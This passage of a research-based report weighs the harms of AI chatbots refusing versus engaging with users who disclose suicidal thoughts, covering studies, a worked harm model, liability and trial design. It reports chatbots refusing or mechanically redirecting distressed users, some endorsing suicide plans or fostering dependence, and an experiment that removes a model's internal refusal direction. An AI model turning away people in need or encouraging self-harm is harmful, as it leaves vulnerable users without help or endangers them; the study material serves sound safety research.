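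That is a substantial difference, but Therabot is a poor guide to how ChatGPT affects a suicidal user. The researchers excluded people who were actively suicidal. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in when someone seemed to be at risk, which is follow-up that ordinary chatbots lack. The waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people given a new tool expect to improve and those left waiting may be disappointed.

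The most striking reports of benefit come from users of Replika. Bethanie Maples and other researchers at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used the chatbot and reported in 2024 that 3% credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. If even a few of those 30 students were right, the benefit was large. But people can be mistaken about why a crisis passed, since suicidal thoughts often fade without help. The survey also reached only living, current users, so it could not have counted anyone who died by suicide after using Replika.

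This result is compatible with Replika's poor performance in the simulated crises. The students used an earlier version, and the same chatbot could comfort one lonely person and endorse another's suicide plan. If both happen, only comparing similar users who get different responses can show which is more common.

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned suicidal people to either a chatbot that discusses their thoughts or one that only redirects them. Trials like Therabot's can't substitute for one because they excluded suicidal people.

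## What harm can refusing or redirecting do?

A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide can't encourage it, but a user who has just told it she wants to die still has to decide what to do next. She might call a crisis line, try another chatbot or tell nobody. Researchers have measured how often chatbots refuse and what they write instead, but they know very little about what happens to the user afterward.

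### How a refusal could hurt someone

The most immediate harm would be feeling rejected. Many people confide in chatbots because they don't expect to be judged. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* that users may feel judged if the chatbot then draws back. They cite research in which people who felt stigmatized hid their mental illness or were less likely to stick with treatment. That research concerned other people's reactions, and a machine's reaction may matter less.

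A refusal also cuts a disclosure short. If the woman learns that the subject is off limits, she may stop mentioning it, so the chatbot can't ask whether she is safe or help her decide whom to tell. She may also disguise her thoughts as fiction, like the writer in Saltz and Leibowicz's primer, which makes the danger harder to notice.

A user who is turned away may go to another chatbot instead. Companion chatbots did much worse than general-purpose ones in Liao and colleagues' simulated crises, so a company that bans the subject could send its users to a more dangerous product. A ban also blocks conversations that are safer than they used to be, since leading models are far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly, according to Axios' *Study* (2026).

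A refusal could do good if it led the user to talk to a friend or a doctor. Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes that a chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to people. But *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which people's intentions to seek help from chatbots for suicidal thoughts seemed largely unrelated to their intentions to seek it from other people. If that is right, a chatbot's refusal would not reliably lead users to seek help from a person.

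| Possible step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A chatbot refuses someone who discloses suicidal thoughts | Good: frequent in a few models, rare in most |
| The person feels rejected | Thin: one small survey, some interviews and users' own accounts |
| The person stops disclosing, to the chatbot or to anyone | None for chatbots |
| The person moves to a worse source | None |
| The person follows the referral | Some from other settings, where many people don't |
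| The person becomes more or less suicidal | None |

Nearly all studies of refusal and redirection rate chatbots' replies. They don't measure what happens to users, so they can show that a reply is poor by clinical standards but not that it hurt anyone.

The exception is the survey in *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which asked people what they thought of refusals. The participants were 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had run into refusals, and 21 mental health professionals. They rated the psychological impact of example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as the midpoint. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Across both groups, the average was 3.49 for the effect within the first few hours and 4.07 for the effect over days or longer.

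On average, people expected a refusal to do slight harm on the day and none in the long run. This is milder than the abandonment and invalidation that users describe in the earlier research Tang and colleagues cite. But users' ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.92 on a seven-point scale, so some must have thought the refusals quite harmful and others quite helpful. The examples came from news stories and Reddit posts, where bad experiences are overrepresented. Participants were also mostly judging what had happened to someone else, and a person in crisis might react more strongly.

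### Refusing harmless questions

The best-known test of what chatbots decline to answer used requests for information rather than disclosures. Ryan McBain of the research organization RAND and his colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide and had 13 clinicians rate the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. They then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, producing 9,000 replies. Petrova (2025) describes the results in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*.

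The chatbots handled the most dangerous questions well, never answering one directly. ChatGPT and Claude also answered every question that clinicians rated very low risk. But between those extremes, the clinicians' ratings made little difference. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that the odds of a direct answer did not differ significantly between very-low-risk questions and those rated low, medium or high.

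Gemini was the most cautious, directly answering only 25% of very-low-risk questions. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) gives "What state has the highest suicide rate?" as an example of one it declined. A student who asked that would have lost a little time, but ChatGPT's refusals could have done more harm. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, ChatGPT tended to avoid questions about therapy, including one about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Someone asking that is quite likely to be suicidal or to know someone who is. When ChatGPT deflected a question, it also consistently gave an outdated hotline number.

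In these results, ChatGPT both refused too much and answered too much, so OpenAI could have reduced both errors by having it refuse different questions. This is evidence that developers can reduce one error without increasing the other.

McBain and his colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in October 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. Clinicians also rated only the risk of answering each question, not the risk of declining to answer it. The researchers could therefore identify refusals that seemed unnecessary, but couldn't measure how much harm those refusals might do.

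### A model that stopped inviting users to say more

Judd and colleagues tested how a language model responds when someone gradually discloses risk factors. They recruited 43 American therapists and trainees to play fictional clients talking to OLMo-2-32b, an open model about as capable as GPT-4o mini. Each client revealed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or past self-injury, one at a time and in an order that differed between clients. The participants assessed each of the model's replies, 829 in total.

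The replies nearly always showed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but only 14% invited the client to keep talking about the problem. These invitations became rarer as clients disclosed more risk factors. The estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% when a client disclosed past self-injury in the first message, but 0.8% when the same disclosure came seventh, after six other risk factors.

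This is much subtler than a refusal. A reply can be kind and useful without inviting the user to say more, and the user can always write another message. The model also became more likely to name the risk as the conversation went on, so it was still detecting the danger. But a hesitant person who has just made a seventh painful disclosure may take the lack of a question as a sign to stop.

The falling rate is hard to interpret because every message added a risk factor, so the conversation grew longer as the signs of risk accumulated. The model might have stopped inviting people to continue in any conversation of that length, whatever the topic. Judd and colleagues did not include an equally long conversation without risk factors for comparison.

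Current chatbots also seem to behave differently. When Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots in September 2026, 14 offered to continue the conversation in more than 80% of their replies to a suicidal user who had declined outside help.

### Crisis lines in the middle of therapy

A referral can do harm by interrupting something useful. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) examined this in prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients describe a traumatic memory in detail while a therapist helps them keep their attention on it. Patients are often very distressed during the exercise, as the therapist expects. If the therapist suddenly suggests calling emergency services, the patient may learn that the memory really is too dangerous to face.

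The researchers had four models play the therapist in 250 scenarios, and three other models judged the replies. The judges flagged 274 cases in which a reply inappropriately brought up crisis lines or emergency services. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for 139 of them, Qwen 3.5 for 83, GPT-OSS-20B for 50 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for two. Each case appears to be one judge's verdict, so a single bad reply could count three times. The flagged cases were roughly 9% of about 3,000 verdicts.

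Some replies got the situation wrong. Gemini, for example, responded to a patient's memory of being held hostage as if the patient were still a hostage, and told the patient to follow the authorities' instructions.

A second experiment used cognitive restructuring, an exercise in which a therapist helps a client question an unhelpful thought and find a more balanced one. The researchers took 29 ordinary exercises and added a sentence in which the client mentioned distress such as thoughts of self-harm. The judges rarely found safety messages in Sonnet's replies to the original exercises, but found them in 31% of its replies to the altered ones. Sonnet typically acknowledged the client's thoughts, completed the exercise and then checked on the client's safety.

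Suhas and colleagues count this as interference with therapy, which seems too harsh, since Sonnet did the exercise and also asked about self-harm. A therapist whose client mentions thoughts of self-harm ought to ask about them, and the clinicians behind SAFE-Teen would fail a chatbot that didn't. GPT-OSS-20B's failure is more worrying. It completed 92% of the original exercises but only 71% of the altered ones, and in two cases it returned an empty reply, which wouldn't give a client who mentioned self-harm even a phone number to call.

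The paper's title names safety training as the cause, but the researchers did not compare models with and without it. No clinicians rated the replies, and no patients took part. The most alarming scores, for patients at imminent risk, come from only six scenarios, and the paper lists Sonnet's appropriateness score for them as 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another. The experiments better support a narrower point, that giving a crisis number has a downside in some conversations, so developers can't assume that giving one in response to every painful message is harmless.

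A chatbot can also redirect badly by urging too drastic a step. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a study of simulated treatment planning for veterans, in which GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for all of them, no matter how acute their risk was. Real users may already fear involuntary hospitalization, and a chatbot that responded this way could discourage them from disclosing anything again.

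### Why a disclosure can trigger a refusal

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, ran the most detailed study of how models respond to disclosures. They used 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 social media posts from a collection for detecting self-harm, and 243 posts from X that human annotators had marked as self-harm. Eight models replied to each post under four conditions:

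1. The model received only the post.
2. It also received a label that identified suicidal or self-harm themes in the post.
3. It received a response protocol, developed with clinicians, but no label.
4. It received both the label and the protocol.

The protocol has three levels of concern. For people in crisis, the model is to put immediate safety and connection to others first. At the middle level, it is to validate the person's feelings, ask directly about safety and encourage them to seek support. At the lowest level, it is to respond with empathy, without unnecessary talk of crisis services.

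Goel and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-nano, to check whether each reply was a refusal, which included giving a referral in place of a real response. They also used it to check for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, giving inaccurate information, agreeing uncritically or claiming too much certainty. They called a reply risky if it had at least one of these faults.

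When given only the post, Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of the time, depending on the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% to 19% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 3% to 7%. The other five models almost never refused. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B are small models that anyone can download, so a company that builds a cheap product on one of them could unintentionally create a chatbot that turns suicidal users away.

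Models that engaged weren't necessarily safe. Between 18% and 64% of replies to the Reddit posts were risky, depending on the model. Labeling the posts increased the share of risky replies for half of the models and significantly reduced it for none. Llama's refusals, for example, fell from 13% to 1%, but its risky replies rose from 56% to 72%. On the X posts, the share of Gemma-3-27B's replies with inaccurate information, including irrelevant or unreliable support resources, rose from 14% to 63%. Developers could therefore make a chatbot's replies worse if they only tell it that a user is suicidal, even if their detector is good.

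The protocol worked much better. By itself, it significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and it also reduced refusals in the models that refused most. With both the protocol and the label, only 2% to 7% of replies were risky.

Some of that improvement may come from tailoring the protocol to the test, because the same team developed the protocol and adapted the list of faults. The list may also understate the risk of refusing, because only four of its 29 faults concern inattention. The other 25 mostly concern things a reply gets wrong, and a two-line refusal contains few statements that could be wrong.

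To find out why models refuse disclosures, the researchers looked at their internal activity. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. Goel and colleagues recorded these for ordinary harmful requests and for harmless ones, averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other:

refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

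The calculated direction describes how the model's activity differs when it processes a harmful request. The calculation used no requests about suicide or self-harm, but the direction still helped predict which disclosures a model would refuse. Given one disclosure that Llama refused and one that it answered, the refused one lies further along this direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For Phi-4-mini, the figure ranges from 73% to 90%.

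To test whether the direction causes refusals or only predicts them, the team removed it from the models' activations as they ran. For example, if a model had only two activations, 3 and 4, and the first measured position along the refusal direction, removing that direction would leave 0 and 4. Llama's refusals of harmful requests fell from 87% to 2%. In samples chosen to include many refused disclosures, its refusals of disclosures fell from 30–39% to under 1%. Removing a random direction instead had little effect.

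When Llama refuses a person who writes that he wants to die, it seems to use some of the same internal mechanisms as when it refuses a request for malware. Goel and colleagues caution that this overlap doesn't prove the model mistakes the disclosure for a harmful request, but it suggests how a disclosure could trigger a refusal that nobody intended. Training a model to reject dangerous requests may also make it more likely to reject people in distress.

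Simply switching off refusals was a poor remedy. When the researchers did this to two models and tested them on three datasets, risky replies became more common in five of the six comparisons and stayed level in the sixth. On the Reddit posts, the share of risky replies rose from 48% to 72% for Llama and from 45% to 71% for Phi-4-mini. Both models also became less likely to mention suicide or self-harm. The change may have made them less alert to danger as well as less reluctant to reply, which would make it more drastic than training a model to engage. The rise may also partly reflect the scoring, since a full reply can contain more faults than a refusal.

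In another experiment, the researchers left the protocol in place but restored the activity along Phi-4-mini's refusal direction that the protocol had suppressed. Refusals of Reddit posts rose from 2% to 11%, but only 4% of replies were risky, compared with 45% without the protocol. Besides reducing refusals, the protocol must therefore also improve what the model writes when it does engage.

Goel and colleagues still want some refusals, and favor what amounts to a content restriction on instructions for self-harm. Their study can't show how well such a restriction works over a long conversation, because each model wrote a single reply to a single post.

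### Whether people use the crisis number

Redirection can help only if people act on it. Nepal and colleagues summarize research from other settings suggesting that many don't. When people search online about suicide and see information about a crisis line, only a minority call. Many people who leave an emergency department after a suicidal crisis miss their follow-up appointments. Programs that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes toward it, but on average haven't changed whether they seek it. Those with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, a pattern psychologists call help negation.

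No published study appears to show how many people contact a crisis line because a chatbot suggested it. California's yearly reports won't show this either, because they count referrals, not the resulting calls.

Giving a crisis line number is worthwhile even if few people call, because it takes one sentence and those who do call may include people whose lives depend on it. But low uptake weakens the case for giving the number in place of a reply. If one in ten suicidal users would call (an invented figure), a chatbot that offers only the number leaves the other nine with nothing, when it might have helped them by continuing to talk.

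### What chatbots do when the user says no

Many people decline a referral, so a chatbot needs some way to respond when they do. Nepal and colleagues tested how 17 chatbots from eight companies respond, running 150 scripted conversations with each, or 2,550 in all. The simulated user began with one of 15 statements, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to die that day. The user declined each time the chatbot recommended outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

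Every conversation included a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply, but the chatbots differed in how persistent they were. Nepal and colleagues measured persistence as the number of refusals after which a chatbot was still recommending outside help. The average ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Those figures do not rank the chatbots by safety. The table shows what three of them did. The middle three columns give shares of the replies sent while the user was declining help, and the last column gives the share of conversations in which the chatbot made another referral after the subject changed.

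| Chatbot | Average persistence | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking | Referred again later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.94 | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.17 | 94.5% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.01 | 2.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.0% |

Gemini repeated the referral almost every time but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe or offered to continue. That may feel to the user much like being refused ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral at once, but it kept asking about safety and usually mentioned outside help again later. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated the referral, asked about safety and offered to continue, so developers can build a model that both urges a user to get help and stays in the conversation.

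A chatbot that keeps talking with a user but doesn't suggest other help carries a different risk. Across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped recommending outside help sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (correlation −0.80). If a company only stops its chatbot from refusing, some users may come to depend on the chatbot.

Newer versions persisted less than their predecessors in all five product lines where the researchers could compare them, and in OpenAI's two lines average persistence fell by about half. Nobody outside the companies knows why. No one has tested how much persistence is best for a suicidal person, so it's unclear whether the change is for the worse. Repeating a crisis line number may lead someone to call it, or may lead them to end the conversation.

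The near-perfect rate of first referrals probably overstates how well the chatbots would do with real people, because every simulated user stated their suicidal thoughts openly and real people often only hint at them. Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026) found that the models they tested handled indirect signs of risk poorly and relied on formulaic replies. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on other research in which chatbots were good at noticing distress but often failed to refer users to help. Nepal and colleagues also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that companies may add to their apps.

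However persistent they were, the chatbots rarely asked what kept users from getting help. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2%) did so. A person might be afraid of being hospitalized against her will, have had a bad experience with a hotline, or be unable to speak aloud without waking her family. Each obstacle calls for a different suggestion. For example, a crisis line that takes text messages would solve only the last. Programs such as QPR train people to understand such obstacles as part of persuading someone to accept help, but no one has tested whether more users would accept help if a chatbot asked about them.

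## How should a developer estimate harm before restricting a topic?

A harm model is an explicit estimate of who would come to harm under each possible rule, how, and how often. It includes both the harm of engaging with suicidal users and the harm of refusing to. A developer who counts only the first will ban too much, or too little if they count only the second. Much of the data for a harm model is missing, but even rough guesses can show which numbers the decision depends on.

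### What the model has to specify

Suppose an adult tells a general-purpose chatbot that he wants to die. To estimate the harm in conversations like his, the developer has to specify six things:

1. The kind of discussion. This one is a disclosure, not a request for information.
2. The users. They are adults of any age, some of them in acute crisis.
3. The outcome, such as a suicide attempt within a month.
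4. The path to harm. The chatbot might agree that his situation is hopeless, or keep him from telling anyone else.
5. The size of the effect, meaning how many more or fewer attempts follow per 10,000 such conversations.
6. What he would do instead if the chatbot refused.

The right remedy depends on how the chatbot causes harm. If it agrees with a user's despair, the developer can retrain it to reply differently. If it gives instructions for suicide, the developer can block them. Banning the subject makes sense only if discussing it is itself harmful, or if the developer can't fix the chatbot's replies.

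An average over all users can hide greater harm to some of them. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About 75% often found it helpful, and only 3% often found it harmful. Participants who had been suicidal in the past year reported about as much benefit as the others but more harm. For example, 67% of those with active suicidal thoughts had seen a chatbot normalize harmful behavior, discourage them from talking to people or reinforce an unfounded belief, compared with 44% of those without such thoughts. The suicidal participants may have raised riskier subjects, but a developer who relied on the average would still underestimate the danger to them.

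A user whom the chatbot turns away may not talk to a person instead. The most common reason participants gave for using AI was that they didn't want to burden or worry anyone (62%), and 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. A refusal doesn't remove either obstacle. However, 71% were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so a refusal would not have left most of them without any care.

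Some users will follow a referral. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of crisis services, describes a US study in which 44% of suicidal or crisis callers used the mental health care a hotline referred them to. Those people had already chosen to call. If only one in ten chatbot users referred to a hotline called it, and 44% of those callers then used care, about 4 in 100 would reach care, though the call itself might help others.

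Tang and colleagues interviewed six users about what they did after a refusal. One came to think the chatbot had been right, one switched to a different chatbot, and one still felt nobody could help. Six interviews can't show how common each reaction is, but a developer modeling harm needs an estimate for all three.

### The comparison as a sum

The developer can then compare engaging with refusing across every kind of discussion:

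extra harm from engaging = Σ nᵢ × (eᵢ − rᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of conversations of kind i, eᵢ is the harm per conversation if the chatbot engages, and rᵢ is the harm per conversation if it refuses. Σ adds up the results for all kinds. Benefits count as reductions in harm. The developer should restrict only the kinds for which eᵢ is greater than rᵢ.

For a suicide attempt, eᵢ and rᵢ can be the rates of attempts after each response. The developer needs only the difference between these rates, which a randomized trial can measure. The number of those users who would have attempted suicide if chatbots didn't exist is the same for both responses, so it cancels out of the difference.

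### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million weekly users. If 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, and each has one such conversation, it receives 15,000 disclosures a week. The other numbers in this example are invented. The outcome is a suicide attempt within a month, and for method requests, "engages" means the chatbot provides the information.

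| Kind of discussion | Conversations per week | Attempts per 10,000 if it engages | Attempts per 10,000 if it refuses | Extra attempts from one week's conversations if it engages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures | 15,000 | 50 | 54 | −6 |
| Facts, fiction and worried friends | 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −1 |
| Method requests | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | +20 |
| Total | 117,000 | | | +13 |

If the developer considered only the total, it would ban the subject, because engaging with everything leads to 13 more attempts than refusing everything. But all of the extra harm comes from method requests, so a narrower rule does better than either:

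| Rule | Attempts following one week's conversations |
|---|---|
| Engage with everything | 125 |
| Refuse everything | 112 |
| Refuse only method requests | 105 |

Developers have a stronger case for restricting information about suicide methods than for refusing to talk with people who disclose suicidal thoughts. If a chatbot refuses to respond to a disclosure, the person may lose the only conversation he was willing to have. Someone who asks about methods loses only the information, since the chatbot can withhold it and still ask whether he is safe.

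The narrow rule requires the chatbot to recognize a method request, even one that a user disguises as fiction. If the chatbot wrongly answered none of these requests, the narrow rule would lead to seven fewer attempts than a total ban. Each 1% that it wrongly answers adds 0.2 attempts, so the ban is better only if the chatbot answers more than 35% of method requests (7 / 0.2). This assumes that the ban works perfectly, which no real ban would.

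### The break-even point

The least certain number in the example is the 50 attempts per 10,000 disclosures when the chatbot engages. It depends on how often the chatbot handles a disclosure badly. Suppose that, compared with refusing, a good conversation prevents 10 attempts per 10,000 and a bad one causes 90. If 6% of conversations go badly, the difference from refusing is

0.06 × 90 − 0.94 × 10 = −4

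which gives the 50 in the table, four fewer than the 54 after a refusal. Engaging and refusing break even when 10% of conversations go badly, because 0.10 × 90 equals 0.90 × 10. If 15% go badly, engaging leads to five more attempts per 10,000 than refusing, and the developer should stop until it has improved the replies.

The right rule can therefore differ between products. Companion chatbots did far worse than the best general-purpose ones in simulated crises, so their makers have a much stronger case for refusing. But simulations can't show exactly how far above or below its break-even point a product is, because researchers choose difficult scenarios.

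A developer should also try a range of values for each guess. For disclosures, it might conclude that engaging could lead to anywhere from 20 fewer attempts per 10,000 to 10 more. For method requests, it might find that answering leads to between 20 and 300 more. It can restrict method information immediately, because every value in that range is an increase in attempts. The range for disclosures includes zero, so the developer can't tell from this estimate which rule is better.

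### Who should have to prove their case?

When the evidence is inconclusive, people who favor caution want developers to refuse to discuss a topic until someone shows that discussing it is safe, because a company can lift a ban but can't reverse a death. Minors have had less time to learn when to distrust a chatbot, and no published trial appears to have tested a chatbot that discusses suicidal thoughts with suicidal teenagers. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed only adults, but the younger ones reported more harm even though they didn't use AI more often.

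Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue strongly against refusing people in crisis, but they limit their proposals to adults and older adolescents. They want stricter safeguards for younger children.

The mental health professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed generally supported referring users to human care. One reasoned that nobody knows how a user will interpret what an AI writes, so deferring to professionals is best.

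But nobody knows how a user will interpret a refusal either, and the same professional acknowledged that users might think the AI was giving up on them. Tang and colleagues argue that developers should treat a refusal as a psychological intervention, with an intended effect and a theory of how the refusal produces it. By that standard, refusing is as untested as engaging, and a death after either is irreversible. Saltz and Leibowicz write that cutting off a conversation when a chatbot could have helped may itself be a harm.

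Some people will still hold a company more responsible for deaths its product causes than for deaths it fails to prevent. A harm model can include that view as a weight. In the example, bad conversations cause 5.4 attempts per 10,000 disclosures (0.06 × 90), while good ones prevent 9.4 (0.94 × 10). If the developer counts each attempt it causes twice, the weighted harm is 10.8, which exceeds the 9.4 prevented, so the developer should refuse. A company that uses such a weight should disclose it, because it can change the decision.

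However, a company that designs a warm, attentive chatbot shares responsibility for what happens when that warmth suddenly stops. Several of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed had come to see the chatbot as a friend or confidant, and one felt he was losing a friend when it refused.

The burden of proof should therefore depend on the kind of discussion. Anyone who wants a chatbot to provide information about suicide methods should have to show that this is safe, because the possible harm is severe and legitimate users lose little without it. When a user discloses suicidal thoughts, neither engaging nor refusing should be the default, and a company that imposes either response on millions of people should have to test it.

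For now, a developer can give crisis resources and continue the conversation. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six responses to an explicit suicidal disclosure, and participants most preferred the one that acknowledged what the person had said and then showed crisis resources. Participants who had not been suicidal in the past year clearly preferred responses that offered resources or a handoff to a human over those that focused on talking. Among those with two or more signs of high risk, that preference almost disappeared. People in crisis may be wrong about what will keep them safe, but they are less likely to stay in the conversation after a reply they dislike.

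### Why harm from refusing rarely reaches court

Lawsuits make companies pay more attention to the harm of engaging than to the harm of refusing. If a chatbot encourages someone who later dies, its words remain in the chat log. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, notes that the recorded messages in the cases against OpenAI are striking.

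When a chatbot refuses to discuss suicide, the log may end with a crisis number. To a family that finds it, the company will appear to have acted responsibly, and the log won't show what the person did next. To win in court, the family would have to prove that the refused conversation would have saved the person's life. If the person told no one else, the family may not even know that a chatbot refused to talk.

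US law adds to the imbalance. Search engines have immunity when they show users what other people have written about suicide, according to a former Google lawyer writing in Scroll.in. A chatbot writes its own reply, so its maker may not have that protection. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports that by October 2025 no court had ruled on whether the immunity law, Section 230, covers AI-generated text. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle suits by several families over teenagers' suicides, but settlements don't produce rulings to guide other companies.

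Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, predict that companies facing such lawsuits will refer users to a crisis line even when nobody has mentioned suicide, or end conversations. They argue that heavy moderation on social media has already driven discussions of suicide to places with less oversight. Kaveladze and colleagues claim that some major chatbots already avoid people in crisis to protect the companies that make them.

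That is plausible, but neither article includes internal evidence of companies' motives. OpenAI has faced many of these lawsuits and still instructs ChatGPT, in its published rules for adults, to stay in the conversation, so legal risk evidently isn't the only factor.

Tang and colleagues worry that laws like California's SB 243 also encourage standardized replies that are easy to defend. A company can prove it displayed a hotline number much more easily than it can prove a conversation helped.

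Miers and Yeh suggest considering a liability shield similar to Section 230. Kaveladze and colleagues propose a safe harbor, which would protect only developers who can show that their product follows guidelines for crisis support. The safe harbor is the better idea, because a broad shield could also protect a company whose chatbot encourages suicide, and lawsuits are one of the few outside pressures on companies to prevent that. But if the guidelines required only a crisis number, the safe harbor would encourage developers to have their chatbots refuse to discuss suicide. Several of the people proposing the safe harbor worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot and could benefit from the protection.

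### Tests that would supply the missing numbers

The safest tests use simulated patients. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a test that compared conversations with and without an added safety layer. Clinical psychologists judged the replies without knowing which version produced them. *VERA-MH* (2026) introduces another, which simulates suicidal users and scores a chatbot's replies against clinical criteria.

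A developer can use such tests to catch a dangerous version before releasing it. But VERA-MH measures whether a chatbot is safe, not whether it helps. According to Varadarajan and colleagues, nobody has shown that any evaluation of this kind predicts what happens to real high-risk users. The ratings are also imprecise, since clinicians who rated replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

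To learn whether suicidal people do better after one response than another, researchers have to randomly assign real people to different responses, and a Dutch suicide prevention helpline has shown that this is possible. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) randomized 1,222 visitors to the helpline's website who had taken an anonymous self-test, had severe suicidal thoughts and were reluctant to make contact. Everyone chose a reason for their reluctance from a list. One group then read the usual advice, while the other read a message that addressed the reason they had chosen and quoted counselors and a person who had sought help. Both groups could then click a link to the helpline.

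The tailored message didn't lead more people to click the link, though it had seemed likely to help. Among those who finished, 33.1% of the people who got the message used the link, compared with 35.7% of the others (odds ratio 0.87, interval 0.64 to 1.18). Those who got the message did rate themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later. A developer that relied on these stated intentions would conclude that the message had worked, even though it hadn't increased clicks.

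About 37% of participants left before the end (40% of those who got the tailored message and 34% of the others). If none of the people who left used the link, the rates of link use fall to 20% and 24%. In a chatbot trial, people might also leave because a reply upset them, so researchers should count everyone they assigned, not just those who finished.

A chatbot trial could compare a brief referral with a conversation that follows a clinician-written protocol, with both groups getting crisis resources. The researchers would need an outcome that doesn't favor either response. Clicks on a crisis link would favor the brief referral, because the user has nothing else to do. Conversation length would favor the protocol, even if users were becoming dependent on the chatbot. It would be better to ask everyone the next day, in the same words, whether their suicidal thoughts have become worse.

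Developers can also ask whether the person has told anyone. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbots more often suggested professional or crisis support were no more likely to have contacted a professional (odds ratio 1.09, interval 0.66 to 1.86). Those whose chatbots more often suggested a friend, relative or peer had higher odds of having contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). This doesn't show that the suggestion works, because chatbots may mostly suggest friends to people who mention having some. A trial could easily test whether it does.

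The researchers should fix a non-inferiority margin before they start. Suppose 30% of people would feel worse the next day after a brief referral, and the researchers would accept at most two percentage points more after a conversation. By the formula for non-inferiority trials, they would need about 8,200 people per group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.02² ≈ 8,200

If one user in ten consented and answered the follow-up question, the chatbot in the example would need about 165,000 disclosures, or 11 weeks' worth. Collecting them would take longer in practice, because many of the same people return each week.

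Suicide attempts are much harder to study. Researchers would need about a million people to detect the hypothetical difference between 50 and 54 attempts per 10,000, and only the largest companies have that many suicidal users. Chat logs also don't reliably record attempts, so researchers would have to use hospital records, with the users' permission.

The trial would also need an independent board to check the results at planned points and end the trial early if one group was clearly doing worse. If the board checked five times and applied the usual 5% threshold each time, the chance of a false alarm would be about 14%, so each check would need a stricter threshold. The board could reasonably stop the trial on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

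People in crisis may not be able to give meaningful consent, so a company should ask users for consent in advance, when they are calm, and begin with adults. An ethics committee should approve the plan, including what happens if someone is in immediate danger. *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026) describes a randomized study of AI support for stress with some of these safeguards. Participants gave consent and received crisis line details, and the study had an approved protocol for responding to serious distress. No participant needed the protocol, but the researchers hadn't set out to recruit people in crisis.

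Companies already change how their chatbots respond to suicidal users without publishing trials of the effects. For example, the newer chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested stop offering referrals sooner than their predecessors. Some people will object to randomly assigning suicidal users a response that may turn out to be worse, but a company that introduced such a change to randomly chosen users first and measured the results would expose fewer people to a mistake than if it released the change to everyone at once.

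Outsiders also need access to the data. A company that studies its own chatbot might find evidence that families could use against it in court, so it has a reason not to look. Participants at a workshop that Saltz and Leibowicz helped prepare wanted a trusted third party to hold sensitive conversations and share them with researchers. That would also make it harder for a company to publish only its favorable results. But conversations about suicide are among the most private records a company has, so the third party would need strict limits on who could see them and why.

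### The same steps for past trauma

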